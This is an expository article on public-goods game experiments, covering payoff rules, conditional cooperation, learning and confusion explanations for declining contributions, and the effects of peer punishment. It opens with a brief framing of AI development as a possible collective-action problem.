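# What sustains cooperation in public-goods experiments, and what it implies for AI competition

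## What is a public-goods game?

A public-goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to pay into a shared account that benefits all of them equally. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have used it for decades to study when people cooperate at a cost to themselves. The name comes from *public good*, the economic term for something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air or national defence. Everyone therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means contributing little or nothing while benefiting from what others contribute.

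The game also models situations in which firms or states would all gain if everyone held back, but each has a reason not to. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) counts rival firms' output decisions among public-goods problems, because extra output from one firm lowers the price they all receive. Governments deciding whether to cut emissions, or companies deciding whether to slow AI development, seem to face a similar choice, though how well the game fits the AI case needs to be examined separately.

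One of the earliest tests took place in Stockholm in November 1969. As Ledyard recounts, the Swedish broadcasting company invited residents in, paid them 50 kronor each and asked how much they would give to watch a new programme by two well-known comedians. It would show the programme only if the stated sums covered a cost of 500 kronor. Some groups had to pay what they stated, others a small fixed fee or nothing. The economist Peter Bohm, who reported the test in 1972, concluded that his colleagues might have exaggerated the risk that people would misstate what a public good was worth to them. But only the viewers knew what the programme was worth to them, so their honesty was hard to judge. Later experimenters mostly avoided this problem by using money as the public good, which let them set its value themselves.

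Ledyard describes a simple public-goods game. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Without discussion, each puts between $0 and $5 into an envelope. The experimenter collects the envelopes, doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. If everyone gives $5, everyone leaves with $10. But for each dollar a student gives, that student gets back only 50 cents, and the other three share the other $1.50.

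### The payoff rule

In the usual laboratory form, each player starts a round with an endowment, a number of tokens that the experimenter will later exchange for cash. The player divides the endowment between a private account and the shared account. The part that goes into the shared account is the player's contribution. All players choose at the same time, and each then earns:

**earnings = endowment − own contribution + MPCR × total contributions**

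The *marginal per capita return* (MPCR) is what each member, including the contributor, receives for each token contributed. The total in the formula includes the player's own contribution. Experimenters often describe the same rule to players as a multiplier on the pot. The MPCR is then the multiplier divided by the number of players. When four students share a doubled pot, for example, the MPCR is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

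The individual's interest conflicts with the group's when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is below 1 and the MPCR multiplied by the group size is above 1.

Under the first condition, contributing lowers a player's own earnings. A player who contributes one token gets back only the MPCR, which is less than a token. The loss is the same whatever the others contribute, because the player receives a share of their contributions either way. Contributing nothing is therefore a *dominant strategy* for a selfish player, meaning that someone who cares only about their own earnings does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

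The second condition means that the same token raises the group's total earnings, because every member receives the MPCR from it and these returns add up to more than one token. The group therefore earns the most when all players contribute everything.

A much-used set of numbers comes from Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, whose players formed groups of four, received 20 tokens a round and faced an MPCR of 0.4. Each token in the shared account thus paid 0.4 to each of four people, 1.6 in all. If every player contributes either everything or nothing, the possible earnings are these:

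| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the shared account holds 80 and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider keeps 20 tokens and receives 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the account, for a total of 44, while the other three earn 24 each. A lone contributor ends up with 0.4 × 20 = 8.

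Any contributor in the table who switches to keeping everything earns 12 more tokens: from 32 to 44, from 24 to 36, from 16 to 28, or from 8 to 20. The other three players lose 8 tokens each, 24 in total, so the group ends up 12 tokens poorer. If all four players keep everything for the same reason, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have earned if all had contributed.

Partial contributions work the same way. In one of Fehr and Gächter's practice problems for players, the other three members contribute a total of 30 tokens. A player who contributes nothing earns 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32. A player who contributes 15 keeps 5 and receives 0.4 × 45 = 18, for a total of 23. Contributing 15 tokens therefore reduces the player's earnings by 9, or 0.6 per token.

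Researchers often compare groups by their *efficiency*, which is what a group earns, minus any punishment costs, as a percentage of what it would have earned with full contribution. In the example, a group that contributes nothing earns 80 of a possible 128 tokens, an efficiency of 62.5 percent.

With two players who can only contribute everything or nothing, and an MPCR between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the MPCR is 0.75 and each player has 20 tokens. Each earns 30 if both contribute and 20 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns 15 and the other earns 35. Each player earns more by free-riding, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both contribute than if neither does. The public-goods game extends this problem to larger groups and lets players contribute only some of their tokens.

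### What the laboratory controls

In daily life, people who help pay for a shared project may know one another, fear for their reputations or expect favours in return. Experimenters try to remove these influences or vary them one at a time. For example, Fehr and Gächter took the usual precautions in the sessions they ran with 112 students in early 1996.

The students played for real money. Each token was worth 0.05 Swiss francs, and they earned $34 on average for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. Little money was at stake in a single round, since a player who contributed nothing saved 12 tokens, or 0.60 francs.

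The students also played at computers, never learned who else was in their group, and were not allowed to talk. The experimenters had recruited them by letters to their private addresses, because classroom recruiting would have brought in more people who knew each other. In the basic game, players saw only the group's total contribution after each round, so they could not track any one member's contributions.

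The instructions used neutral wording, describing contributions to a "project" without mentioning cooperation or free-riding. Everyday words for such behaviour are seldom neutral. Fehr and Gächter give the example of "scab" for a strike-breaker. A loaded word in the instructions could change behaviour by itself, making it harder to identify the effect of the payoffs.

Most experiments last for several rounds, often ten. Players either stay in the same group throughout (*partner matching*) or are regrouped every round (*stranger matching*). Fehr and Gächter used both methods. Their stranger sessions usually had 24 people, whom the computer divided at random into new groups of four each round. A player had a 1 in 1,771 chance of being grouped with the same three people in the next round and a better than one in three chance of meeting at least one of them again, though players could not recognise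 each other. Fehr and Gächter also ran a stricter version in which no two players met more than once.

Matching matters because partners might contribute for selfish reasons. A player who expects the others to respond in kind may contribute now so that they contribute later. Strangers have much less reason to do this, so their choices are closer to those people make when they meet only once.

The last design choice is whether players know when the game will end. Fehr and Gächter announced publicly that there would be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, selfish players contribute nothing because there is no future cooperation to protect. If everyone foresees this, they have no reason to contribute in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. So if all players are selfish and rational, and know this of each other, the predicted contribution is zero in every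 round, even among partners. This argument cannot start if players don't know which round is last.

### What players usually do

Real players do not behave as predicted, at least at first. In Ledyard's example of four students with $5 each, the envelopes typically contain $8 to $12 in total, or 40 to 60 percent of the possible $20. Some students give everything, some give nothing, and others give an amount in between.

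Contributions fall when the game is repeated. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, observed that free-riding was rare when people played once, but that groups often came close to it over a fixed series of rounds. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, give the fullest count for the classic experiments, covering 12 without punishment. Average contributions in the first rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave very little.

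Fehr and Schmidt looked at the final round for two reasons. Players have had the most practice by then, so fewer of their choices are likely to be mistakes. Partners and strangers are also in the same position, because no more rounds follow, so the two kinds of experiment can be compared.

The share of players who gave nothing ranged from 54 to 89 percent across the 12 experiments. Some of that variation is related to the payoffs. In one pair of experiments with groups of four and ten, 83 percent of players ended up giving nothing at an MPCR of 0.3, compared with 57 percent at 0.75, where a contributor gets back three quarters of each token.

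Fehr and Gächter saw the same pattern in their own sessions when players could not punish each other. In the final round, strangers contributed an average of 1.9 of their 20 tokens and partners 3.2. Three quarters of the strangers and 53 percent of the partners contributed nothing.

All 12 of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected took place in the United States or western Europe. A much larger recent experiment in western Honduras had a different result. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) recruited 2,591 adults from 134 villages to play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player had 12 lempiras a round, and the researchers doubled the pot, which gives an MPCR of 0.4, the same as in Zurich. Average contributions fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. In the tenth round, 224 players (fewer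 than 9 percent) gave nothing.

It is hard to say which difference between the settings accounts for this. The Hondurans did not know how many rounds they would play. They knew their groupmates came from their own village, but not who they were. The money also mattered more, since players took home between 98 and 290 lempiras in an area where a typical day's cash income is about 50. Any of these might have supported contributions, as might local habits of cooperation that the laboratory studies never measured.

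Ledyard had already warned that public-goods experiments are sensitive to small changes. He listed twelve design choices in even the simple envelope game, among them the number of players, whether they may talk and whether others can see what they give. For each, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions. He contrasted this with experimental markets, where other traders quickly exploit one person's mistake and prices settle anyway. In a public-goods game, one member's odd decision changes everyone's earnings, and no other player can easily correct it.

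In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once in online games with 7,100 participants. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, with an MPCR from 0.06 to 0.7. Some groups could chat. In some games the tokens started in the shared account, and players had to withdraw whatever they wanted to keep. Across the first wave of games, players who could not punish each other contributed nearly three quarters of their endowment on average. That average covers all rounds and mixes very different rules, so it does not contradict the collapse that Fehr and Schmidt documented for final rounds. It does mean that the classic pattern, in which contributions start near the middle and fall towards zero, is specific to games where small groups of anonymous people cannot talk, cannot punish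 and usually know when the game will end.

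## Why do contributions fall over time?

Researchers have two main explanations for why contributions fall when people repeat a public-goods game. The first is that many players are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute more when others do, or when they expect others to. They start out expecting others to contribute, find that the rest of the group gives less than they do, and cut back. The second is that many players start out confused. They want to earn as much as they can but don't realize that contributing costs them money, and they give less as they learn this.

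Both explanations predict the same decline in contributions in an ordinary experiment, so the decline alone is not enough to tell which is right. If the first is right, a group could keep cooperating as long as its members had good reason to expect it of each other. If the second is right, much of the early cooperation was a mistake that players who understood the game would not have made.

### How experimenters identify conditional cooperators

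Suppose a player gives 10 tokens, sees that the others gave 6 on average, and gives 6 in the next round. The player might be matching the others, learning that contributions lose money, or trying to influence what the others do later. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr separated these motives in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001) with a version of Reinhard Selten's 1967 *strategy method*. Under this method, players state what they would do in every possible situation before they know which one will arise.

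The experiment took place in Zurich with 44 students, none of them studying economics. They played in groups of four, with 20 tokens per player and an MPCR of 0.4. Each player made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a 21-row table, stating how much they would contribute for each average amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three members might give.

After everyone had finished, a four-sided die picked one member of each group. That person's contribution was taken from their table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three had contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, the computer looked up the fourth player's entry for 6. If that entry was 5, the group's total was 23 tokens. Any row could therefore affect real earnings, which gave players a reason to fill in every row seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain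 by building a reputation. A selfish player who understood the rules would write zero in all 21 rows.

Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the tables as follows:

| Type of player | Number | Share | What the table looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | 50% | Own contribution rises with the others' average |
| Free-rider | 13 | 30% | Zero in every row |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | 14% | Rises until the others give about 10, then falls |
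| Other | 3 | 7% | A constant single token, or no clear pattern |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and they offered more than the average in just 12 percent of their entries. Fischbacher and colleagues called this conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias.

Plain altruism does not easily explain this pattern. A token in the shared account benefits the group by the same amount whatever the others give. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that standard theories of altruism therefore predict that a person will contribute the same amount regardless of the others' average. People who give more when the average is higher seem to care about something else, such as reciprocating or not ending up worse off than the others.

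### How matching leads to decline

A group can lose most of its contributions in a few rounds even when few of its members are selfish. Suppose that in a group of four, three players each give whatever the other three members averaged in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. The three matchers start with 10 tokens each.

In the second round, each matcher averages the previous round's contributions of 10, 10 and zero, and gives 6.7. In the third round, each averages 6.7, 6.7 and zero, and gives 4.4. In the fourth, each gives 3.0. Each matcher's contribution falls by a third every round because one of the three people they are matching gives nothing.

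Contributions can fall even without a free-rider. If all four players aim for, say, 90 percent of the average, contributions fall by a tenth each round. The table shows what each matching player gives in four groups.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exact matchers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
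| Three exact matchers and a free-rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Three who give 90% and a free-rider | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Contributions hold steady only in the first group. By the fifth round, an observer who saw only the contributions in the last group might conclude that all its members were selfish, though three of them would have kept giving nearly 10 tokens if the others had. This is one reason experimenters have studied punishment and other ways for players to act against a free-rider directly, instead of by withdrawing their own contributions.

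### Testing the explanation on the same people

The example assumes that people behave in repeated games as they do in their tables. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, checked this with 140 students in Zurich. Each student filled in a contribution table and played ten ordinary rounds, with groups redrawn at random each round. In each round, students also guessed the average contribution of the other three members of their group, and earned a little extra for a good guess. If a student guessed 8, the predicted contribution was the amount in the row for 8 of that student's table.

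The mix of types resembled the earlier one: 55 percent conditional cooperators, 23 percent free-riders, 12 percent with hump-shaped tables and 10 percent who fitted no category. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and so did the guesses. In almost every round, students gave less on average than they expected the others to give.

Fischbacher and Gächter then worked out how the students revised their expectations. On average, a new guess followed this rule:

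**new guess = 0.415 × what the others just gave + 0.569 × previous guess + 0.118**

A student who had expected the others to give 8 tokens and saw them give 6 would next expect about 7.2. People moved their expectations part of the way towards what they had seen, rather than simply becoming more pessimistic over time.

To test what would have happened if the students had been different, Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations that started from the real first-round choices, which averaged about 8 tokens. Contributions stayed close to 8 when every simulated player gave exactly what they expected others to give and revised that expectation by the rule above. When the simulated players used the students' real tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. So the decline came from people's willingness to give less than others, and the falling expectations followed from it.

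Free-riders had only a limited effect on the decline. In simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter replaced players' different tables with one average table, in which a player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. Contributions still fell along almost the same path, except near the end. If players expect others to repeat their last contributions, the average contribution under this formula falls from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and levels off at about 1.7. In the experiment, contributions kept falling in the last rounds, and the simulations reproduced this only when they included the full mix of types.

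The close fit is less impressive because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the rule for expectations from the same ten rounds that the simulation had to reproduce. The students' tables also predicted their individual choices only loosely. After accounting for expectations, a one-token difference in the predicted contribution went with a difference of only 0.24 tokens in the actual one, or 0.44 when students who fitted no category were excluded. Students mostly gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students may have been trying to get cooperation going, even among people they would probably not recognise again.

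### The restart experiment

One early explanation is that players start out confused and then learn that free-riding pays. If so, they should keep free-riding once they have learned this. Andreoni tested this by surprising his players, who were students in groups of five, with 50 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. Some played as partners and others as strangers. Over two runs of the experiment, the partners' average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens in the first round to 5.8 in the tenth.

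In the second run, Andreoni then told the students that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds. Nothing else about the game changed, so anyone who had learned that contributing loses money had no reason to forget it. Yet the 15 partners' average contribution returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round-one level. Six of them gave the same amount as in round one, five gave more and four gave less. The 20 strangers' average rose only from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, and fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Andreoni had money for only three of the promised ten rounds, so we don't know how long the partners' recovery would have lasted.

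Fifteen people in three groups is a small sample, but the result has held up. Rachel Croson repeated the experiment with groups of four in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) and also concluded that simple learning could not explain the results. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) compared the two data sets and found that the restart affected partners much more than strangers in both.

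A conditional cooperator has a reason to try again after a restart, since the others might do the same. But a selfish partner may have a reason too, since giving in round 11 might encourage the others to give in rounds 12 and 13. Andreoni also noted that players could understand a single round without having worked out what the fixed ending implies for earlier rounds. The restart is strong evidence against the simplest form of learning, but weaker evidence that players want to be fair.

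### Separating kindness from confusion

Andreoni later tried to measure how much cooperation came from each source, in an experiment published in 1995 and described by Andreoni and Croson. One set of players faced the normal rules. Another set played the same game, but their cash payments depended on how their earnings ranked against those of the other players. A contribution raises everyone else's earnings and costs the contributor money, so under this rule it can only lower the contributor's rank. Free-riding was the best choice in both versions, but in the ranked version the players also could not gain as a group by contributing. Andreoni attributed the contributions they still made to confusion.

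He estimated that confusion accounted for at least a third of all cooperation, and that a taste for cooperating accounted for at least 43 percent. The data also suggested that many players understood they could earn more by free-riding long before they started doing it. They first tried to get others to cooperate, and gave up when that failed.

In a 1997 study, Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey gave each player a private cost of contributing, which changed at random every round. Contributing lost the player money in some rounds and earned money in others, so the experimenters could see how closely choices followed the costs. They found that many players got some satisfaction from giving in itself, but that the size of the benefit to others made no significant difference. A good part of the behaviour fitted neither motive and looked like error. Both errors and contributions decreased over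 the experiment, as one would expect if players were becoming less confused.

### Computer partners and the black box

Another way to detect confusion is to have people play with computer programs instead of other people, so that a contribution loses the player money and benefits nobody else. Later researchers cite Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban's 2002 experiment on kindness and confusion as part of this line of work. The biologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues have since developed the approach the most.

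Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, recruited 616 people in Lausanne and used Fischbacher and Gächter's payoffs and a French translation of their instructions. Before playing with other people, each participant played one round with three computers. The instructions stated that the computers would choose at random and that the participant's decision would not affect anyone else's earnings. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 of 20 tokens.

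That is a high number for people who had just worked through questions about the rules. It suggests that players can pass such questions, which Fischbacher and Gächter took as a sign of understanding, without knowing how to earn the most.

The *black box* goes further and hides the game itself. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) explain in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* that players decide how many virtual coins to put into a box that pays uncertain returns. They do not know the formula or that the box connects them with other people in a public-goods game. They therefore cannot be trying to help others or match their contributions, but they can notice which choices pay.

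In the original version, contributions started at around 40 to 50 percent and dropped to about 15 percent by the sixteenth and last round. The ordinary game produced nearly the same curve. In both, most players gave nothing at the end, while about 4 percent still gave everything.

Similar curves can have different causes, and Burton-Chellew and West accept that the match does not prove that ordinary players learn in this way. First contributions in a black box are little more than guesses, which will often land near the middle of the range. But the experiment shows that contributions can fall gradually from the middle towards zero without disappointed cooperators.

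The learning account also predicts that contributions will fall slowly when players have trouble noticing how their own contributions affect their earnings, because they need to see that effect to learn from it. The effect is harder to notice with a high MPCR or many other contributors. In black-box groups of three, contributions had fallen to 3.0 of 20 coins by round 16 when the MPCR was 0.4, but were still about 10 coins when it was 0.8. Burton-Chellew and West had earlier compared 237 published games and found the same tendency in ordinary experiments. In a longer, 40-round version of the MPCR 0.8 game with simulated groupmates, average contributions did eventually fall to 6.2 coins.

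### What players see after each round

Most experiments show players both the others' contributions and their own earnings. These move together, so it is hard to tell which one players are reacting to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two in the main part of their experiment. Participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, and each group received one of four kinds of feedback.

| Information after each round | Groups | Average fall per round, in percentage points of the endowment |
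|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 |
| The others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| The player's own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Players who saw only their own earnings reduced their contributions from 49 to 18 percent of their endowment, while those who saw only contributions went from 47 to 29 percent. The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate their earnings from the others' contributions, so showing the earnings as well should have made no difference to players who understood the game. Yet contributions fell almost twice as fast when earnings were shown.

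Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of seeing others' contributions as negligible, but their data are less clear. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 21 groups in the comparison, the true figure could be anywhere from about half a point slower to more than two points faster. A two-point effect would be as large as the whole decline in many experiments. Conditional cooperators may also react more strongly to a disappointing payment than to a disappointing average contribution, in which case some of the effect of showing earnings would still be a reaction to other people.

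After the last round, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants whether someone who wanted to earn the most in a single round should base their contribution on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, since giving nothing is the dominant strategy. Only 25 percent said no, while 53 percent said yes and 19 percent said "sometimes". These shares are close to the usual shares of free-riders and conditional cooperators, and Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that some of the people whom researchers classify as fair-minded may just believe that matching others' contributions makes them the most money.

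They also asked 568 participants to pick the statement that best described their motives. Fifty-four percent said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves. Another 28 percent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 percent wanted the group to do well even at their own expense, and 6 percent wanted to earn more than others. If these answers are honest, fairness motivates a sizeable minority but not most players. But participants answered after nine rounds of mostly falling contributions, so some may have been describing what they ended up doing.

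### Is it all confusion?

Several findings are hard to reconcile with the view that contributors are mostly making mistakes. Even when people contribute in games with computers, error may not be the only reason. Burton-Chellew and West concede that people might feel inclined to help even a computer. Someone who cooperates out of habit in daily life may also do so with a computer, where it is pointless, and would still be cooperating with humans for social reasons.

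People also respond sensibly when the incentives change. In Andreoni's ranked version, free-riding still earned the most, but cooperation could no longer benefit the group, and players contributed much less than under the normal rules. People who had simply failed to see that contributing was costly would have had no reason to change. The experiment came before the contribution table, so we can't tell whether those who cut back were the conditional cooperators. Other evidence about incentives is ambiguous. Fewer people give nothing in the final round when the MPCR is high, which could be because people prefer to cooperate when it costs them less, or because they learn more slowly when mistakes cost less.

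Some results contradict any account based on sensible preferences. Experimenters have run games with an MPCR above 1, in which contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. Burton-Chellew and West note that many people in these games still hold back tokens at first and increase their contributions only gradually and moderately.

The two sides disagree about whether conditional cooperation survives practice. In half of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, students filled in the table before playing ten rounds, and in the other half they filled it in afterwards. If conditional cooperation came from inexperience, there should have been far more free-riders among the students who had already played. The numbers were similar. Fourteen students entered all zeros before playing and 18 did so after, while seven matched others' contributions exactly before playing and six did so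 after. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a 2020 study by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, which found that the preference for conditional cooperation weakened with experience.

Most plausibly, confusion and matching both occur in the same groups, and often in the same people. Confusion raises the first contributions and wears off as players see their earnings. How far the other players' contributions then fall depends on how closely they match those of the group. Any estimate of how much of the decline each process explains depends on the feedback players get and how well they understood the rules at the start, so there is no reason to expect one figure to hold for all experiments.

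### Expectations outside the laboratory

Students in Zurich and Lausanne are a narrow basis for conclusions about people in general. *Homo cooperans* (2026), by Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva, Peter Andre and Felix Chopra, draws on 101,123 people in 125 countries who faced a cooperation decision in the Gallup World Poll.

Each participant was paired with a stranger from their own country and could take either $100 or $70, or the equivalent in local currency. If both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. If only one did, that person gave up $30 and the researchers donated nothing. The researchers carried out the decisions of randomly selected participants, though in some countries the choice was hypothetical (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026, *Replication instructions for Homo cooperans*).

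Worldwide, 69 percent chose the smaller amount. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), participants expected only 47 percent of others in their country to do so, and they underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 percent cooperated, while people expected about 48 percent. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) found national cooperation rates from 28 to 92 percent.

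People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate. To test whether expectations change behaviour, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that most of the world's population considers climate change a serious problem. This raised both their expectations of others and their own willingness to cooperate. But the message was about people's concern for the climate, not how others had played. It may also have made the cause seem more important, so some of the effect may not have come from correcting beliefs about cooperation.

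Expectations also matter more here than in an ordinary public-goods game, because a person's sacrifice achieves something only if their partner makes the same choice. Someone who sees a 47 percent chance of that should give up $30 only if the $400 donation is worth at least $64 to them. At 69 percent, it need only be worth about $43. Even a pure altruist, with no interest in fairness or in matching others, would therefore cooperate more after becoming more optimistic about their partner's choice.

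The study also had pairs of people make a single choice, without feedback, so it cannot show whether cooperation would have declined. People who were pleasantly surprised by their partners had no second round to respond in. The study does add evidence that large numbers of people outside universities will accept a real cost for a shared benefit, and that many hold back because they underestimate how much others will cooperate.

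### What should experienced players do?

The two explanations differ most in their predictions for experienced players who know exactly what contributing costs them. Firms and governments can pay people to study their incentives, so they may fit that description better than first-year students do.

If early contributions are mainly mistakes, experienced players should give little from the first round on, so their contributions would hardly decline. Restarting the game should not revive contributions, and it should make no difference whether players see their earnings, the others' choices or both. Explaining the payoffs more clearly would reduce cooperation.

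Conditional cooperators who understand the payoffs can still contribute a lot at first if they expect others to do the same. Earlier games affect them mainly by changing those expectations. A player who has seen contributions collapse in several groups may start low, but could contribute more again after learning that the next group is likely to cooperate. Contributions should still decline whenever the group includes free-riders or people who aim to give slightly less than the average. They could last in a group whose members match each other's contributions exactly and trust one another.

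Selfish players complicate the comparison. Those who contribute early to keep conditional cooperators going look like conditional cooperators themselves until the last rounds.

The available evidence does not fit the pure confusion account. Andreoni reports that when Mark Isaac and James Walker brought back people who had already taken part in a public-goods experiment, contributions again started high and then fell. Ambrus and Pathak's *Cooperation over Finite Horizons* (2011) likewise describes early cooperation followed by breakdown as a robust pattern among experienced players. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker ran a stricter test, in which people played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 25 times, each time against a new opponent. Cooperation still recovered at the start of each new game. By the last game, players had seen the ending about two dozen times, so they almost certainly knew that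 defecting earned them more.

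## Does letting players punish each other help?

*Peer punishment* means paying to reduce another group member's earnings. It lets players target a free-rider instead of cutting their own contributions, which would hurt the other cooperators as much as the free-rider.

Letting players punish each other can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer, because the punisher and the target both lose money.

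### The effect on contributions

The 112 students in Fehr and Gächter's sessions each played ten ordinary rounds and ten rounds with punishment, some in one order and some in the other. In the punishment rounds, they first contributed, then saw what each member of their group had given. They could then assign up to ten points to each of the other three. Every point took away 10 percent of what the target had earned from the contribution stage, and points became more expensive as a player gave more of them to the same person:

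| Points given to one person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the punisher, in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Players never learned who had punished them. The computer also shuffled the list of other members each round, so nobody could follow one person's record over time.

A selfish stranger would never buy points, since they cost money and any improvement in the target's behaviour benefits somebody else. If all players were selfish and knew this of each other, the threat would be empty and contributions would be as low as before. Instead, they rose sharply:

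| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

All ten partner groups gave more with punishment than without. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of partners contributed everything. In one group, each of the four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and all 20 of their tokens in the last round with it.

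The threat of punishment was enough to raise contributions. When strangers who had first played the ordinary game moved on to the version with punishment, their contributions jumped in the first round, before they had seen anyone punished. But strangers never settled on a common standard for how much to give. Their last-round contributions were spread over the whole range, and the most common amount, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14 percent of choices.

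Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group. Partners who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which removed about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Punished players seem to have understood that they were expected to give more. Among partners who received points after giving less than their full endowment, 89 percent gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. For strangers in the same position, 78 percent gave more, by an average of 3.8 tokens.

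Fehr and Gächter attribute people's willingness to pay to punish someone they would probably never meet again to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine running into a group member who had contributed 2 francs when the rest had given between 14 and 18. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance, though people don't always feel what they expect to feel. Anger would explain why students still punished in the last round, and why they punished about as heavily in the stricter version in which no two players met twice.

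In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter again regrouped players every round but used a simpler rate, in which each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Most later experimenters adopted this rate. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, put the resulting rise in contributions at 1.35 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards of social science.

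Some of the effect does not depend on money. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2001), Masclet, Noussair and colleagues repeated the partner experiment with students in Indiana and Lyon and got similar results. In another version, points only expressed disapproval and cost neither side anything. Contributions still rose, though by less than with real fines.

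### What a punishment costs

The earlier example of four players with 20 tokens each shows why higher contributions need not make a group richer. Suppose three players contribute everything, the fourth contributes nothing, and each contributor then pays 1 token to give the free-rider one punishment point.

| What happens in the round | Each of the three contributors earns | The fourth player earns | The group earns |
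|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth player contributes too | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| The fourth player free-rides, and nobody punishes | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The fourth player free-rides and receives three points | 23 | 30.8 | 99.8 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Three punishment points take 30 percent of the free-rider's 44 tokens, or 13.2, leaving 30.8. The free-rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so free-riding no longer pays. But the group's earnings for the round fall by 16.2 tokens, from 116 to 99.8.

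If the free-rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round than if the free-riding had continued, so it recovers the cost of punishing within two rounds. If the free-rider never changes, the group loses another 16.2 tokens every time it punishes. Punishment therefore raises the group's earnings only if the threat of it soon makes it rarely necessary, or if the group would otherwise have stopped cooperating altogether. A group that punished the same person every round would still earn 99.8 tokens per round, compared with 80 if nobody contributed.

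The example also requires all three contributors to punish, because two points would leave the free-rider with 35.2 tokens, still more than contributing would have earned. Each contributor would prefer the others to do the punishing, so punishment is itself a public good. Partners are less tempted to hold back, because a member who spends 1 token and thereby gets the free-rider to contribute fully earns 8 more tokens in the next round, whereas among strangers those 8 tokens go to somebody else.

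In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's sessions, groups with punishment earned roughly 40 percent less than groups in the ordinary game. Partners moved ahead in the fourth round and strangers only in the ninth. In the last round, partners earned about 20 percent more than they did without punishment, and strangers about 10 percent more. Strangers must still have earned less over the ten rounds, because two late rounds of modest gains can't make up for eight rounds of losses that began at roughly 40 percent.

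### Does punishment pay in the long run?

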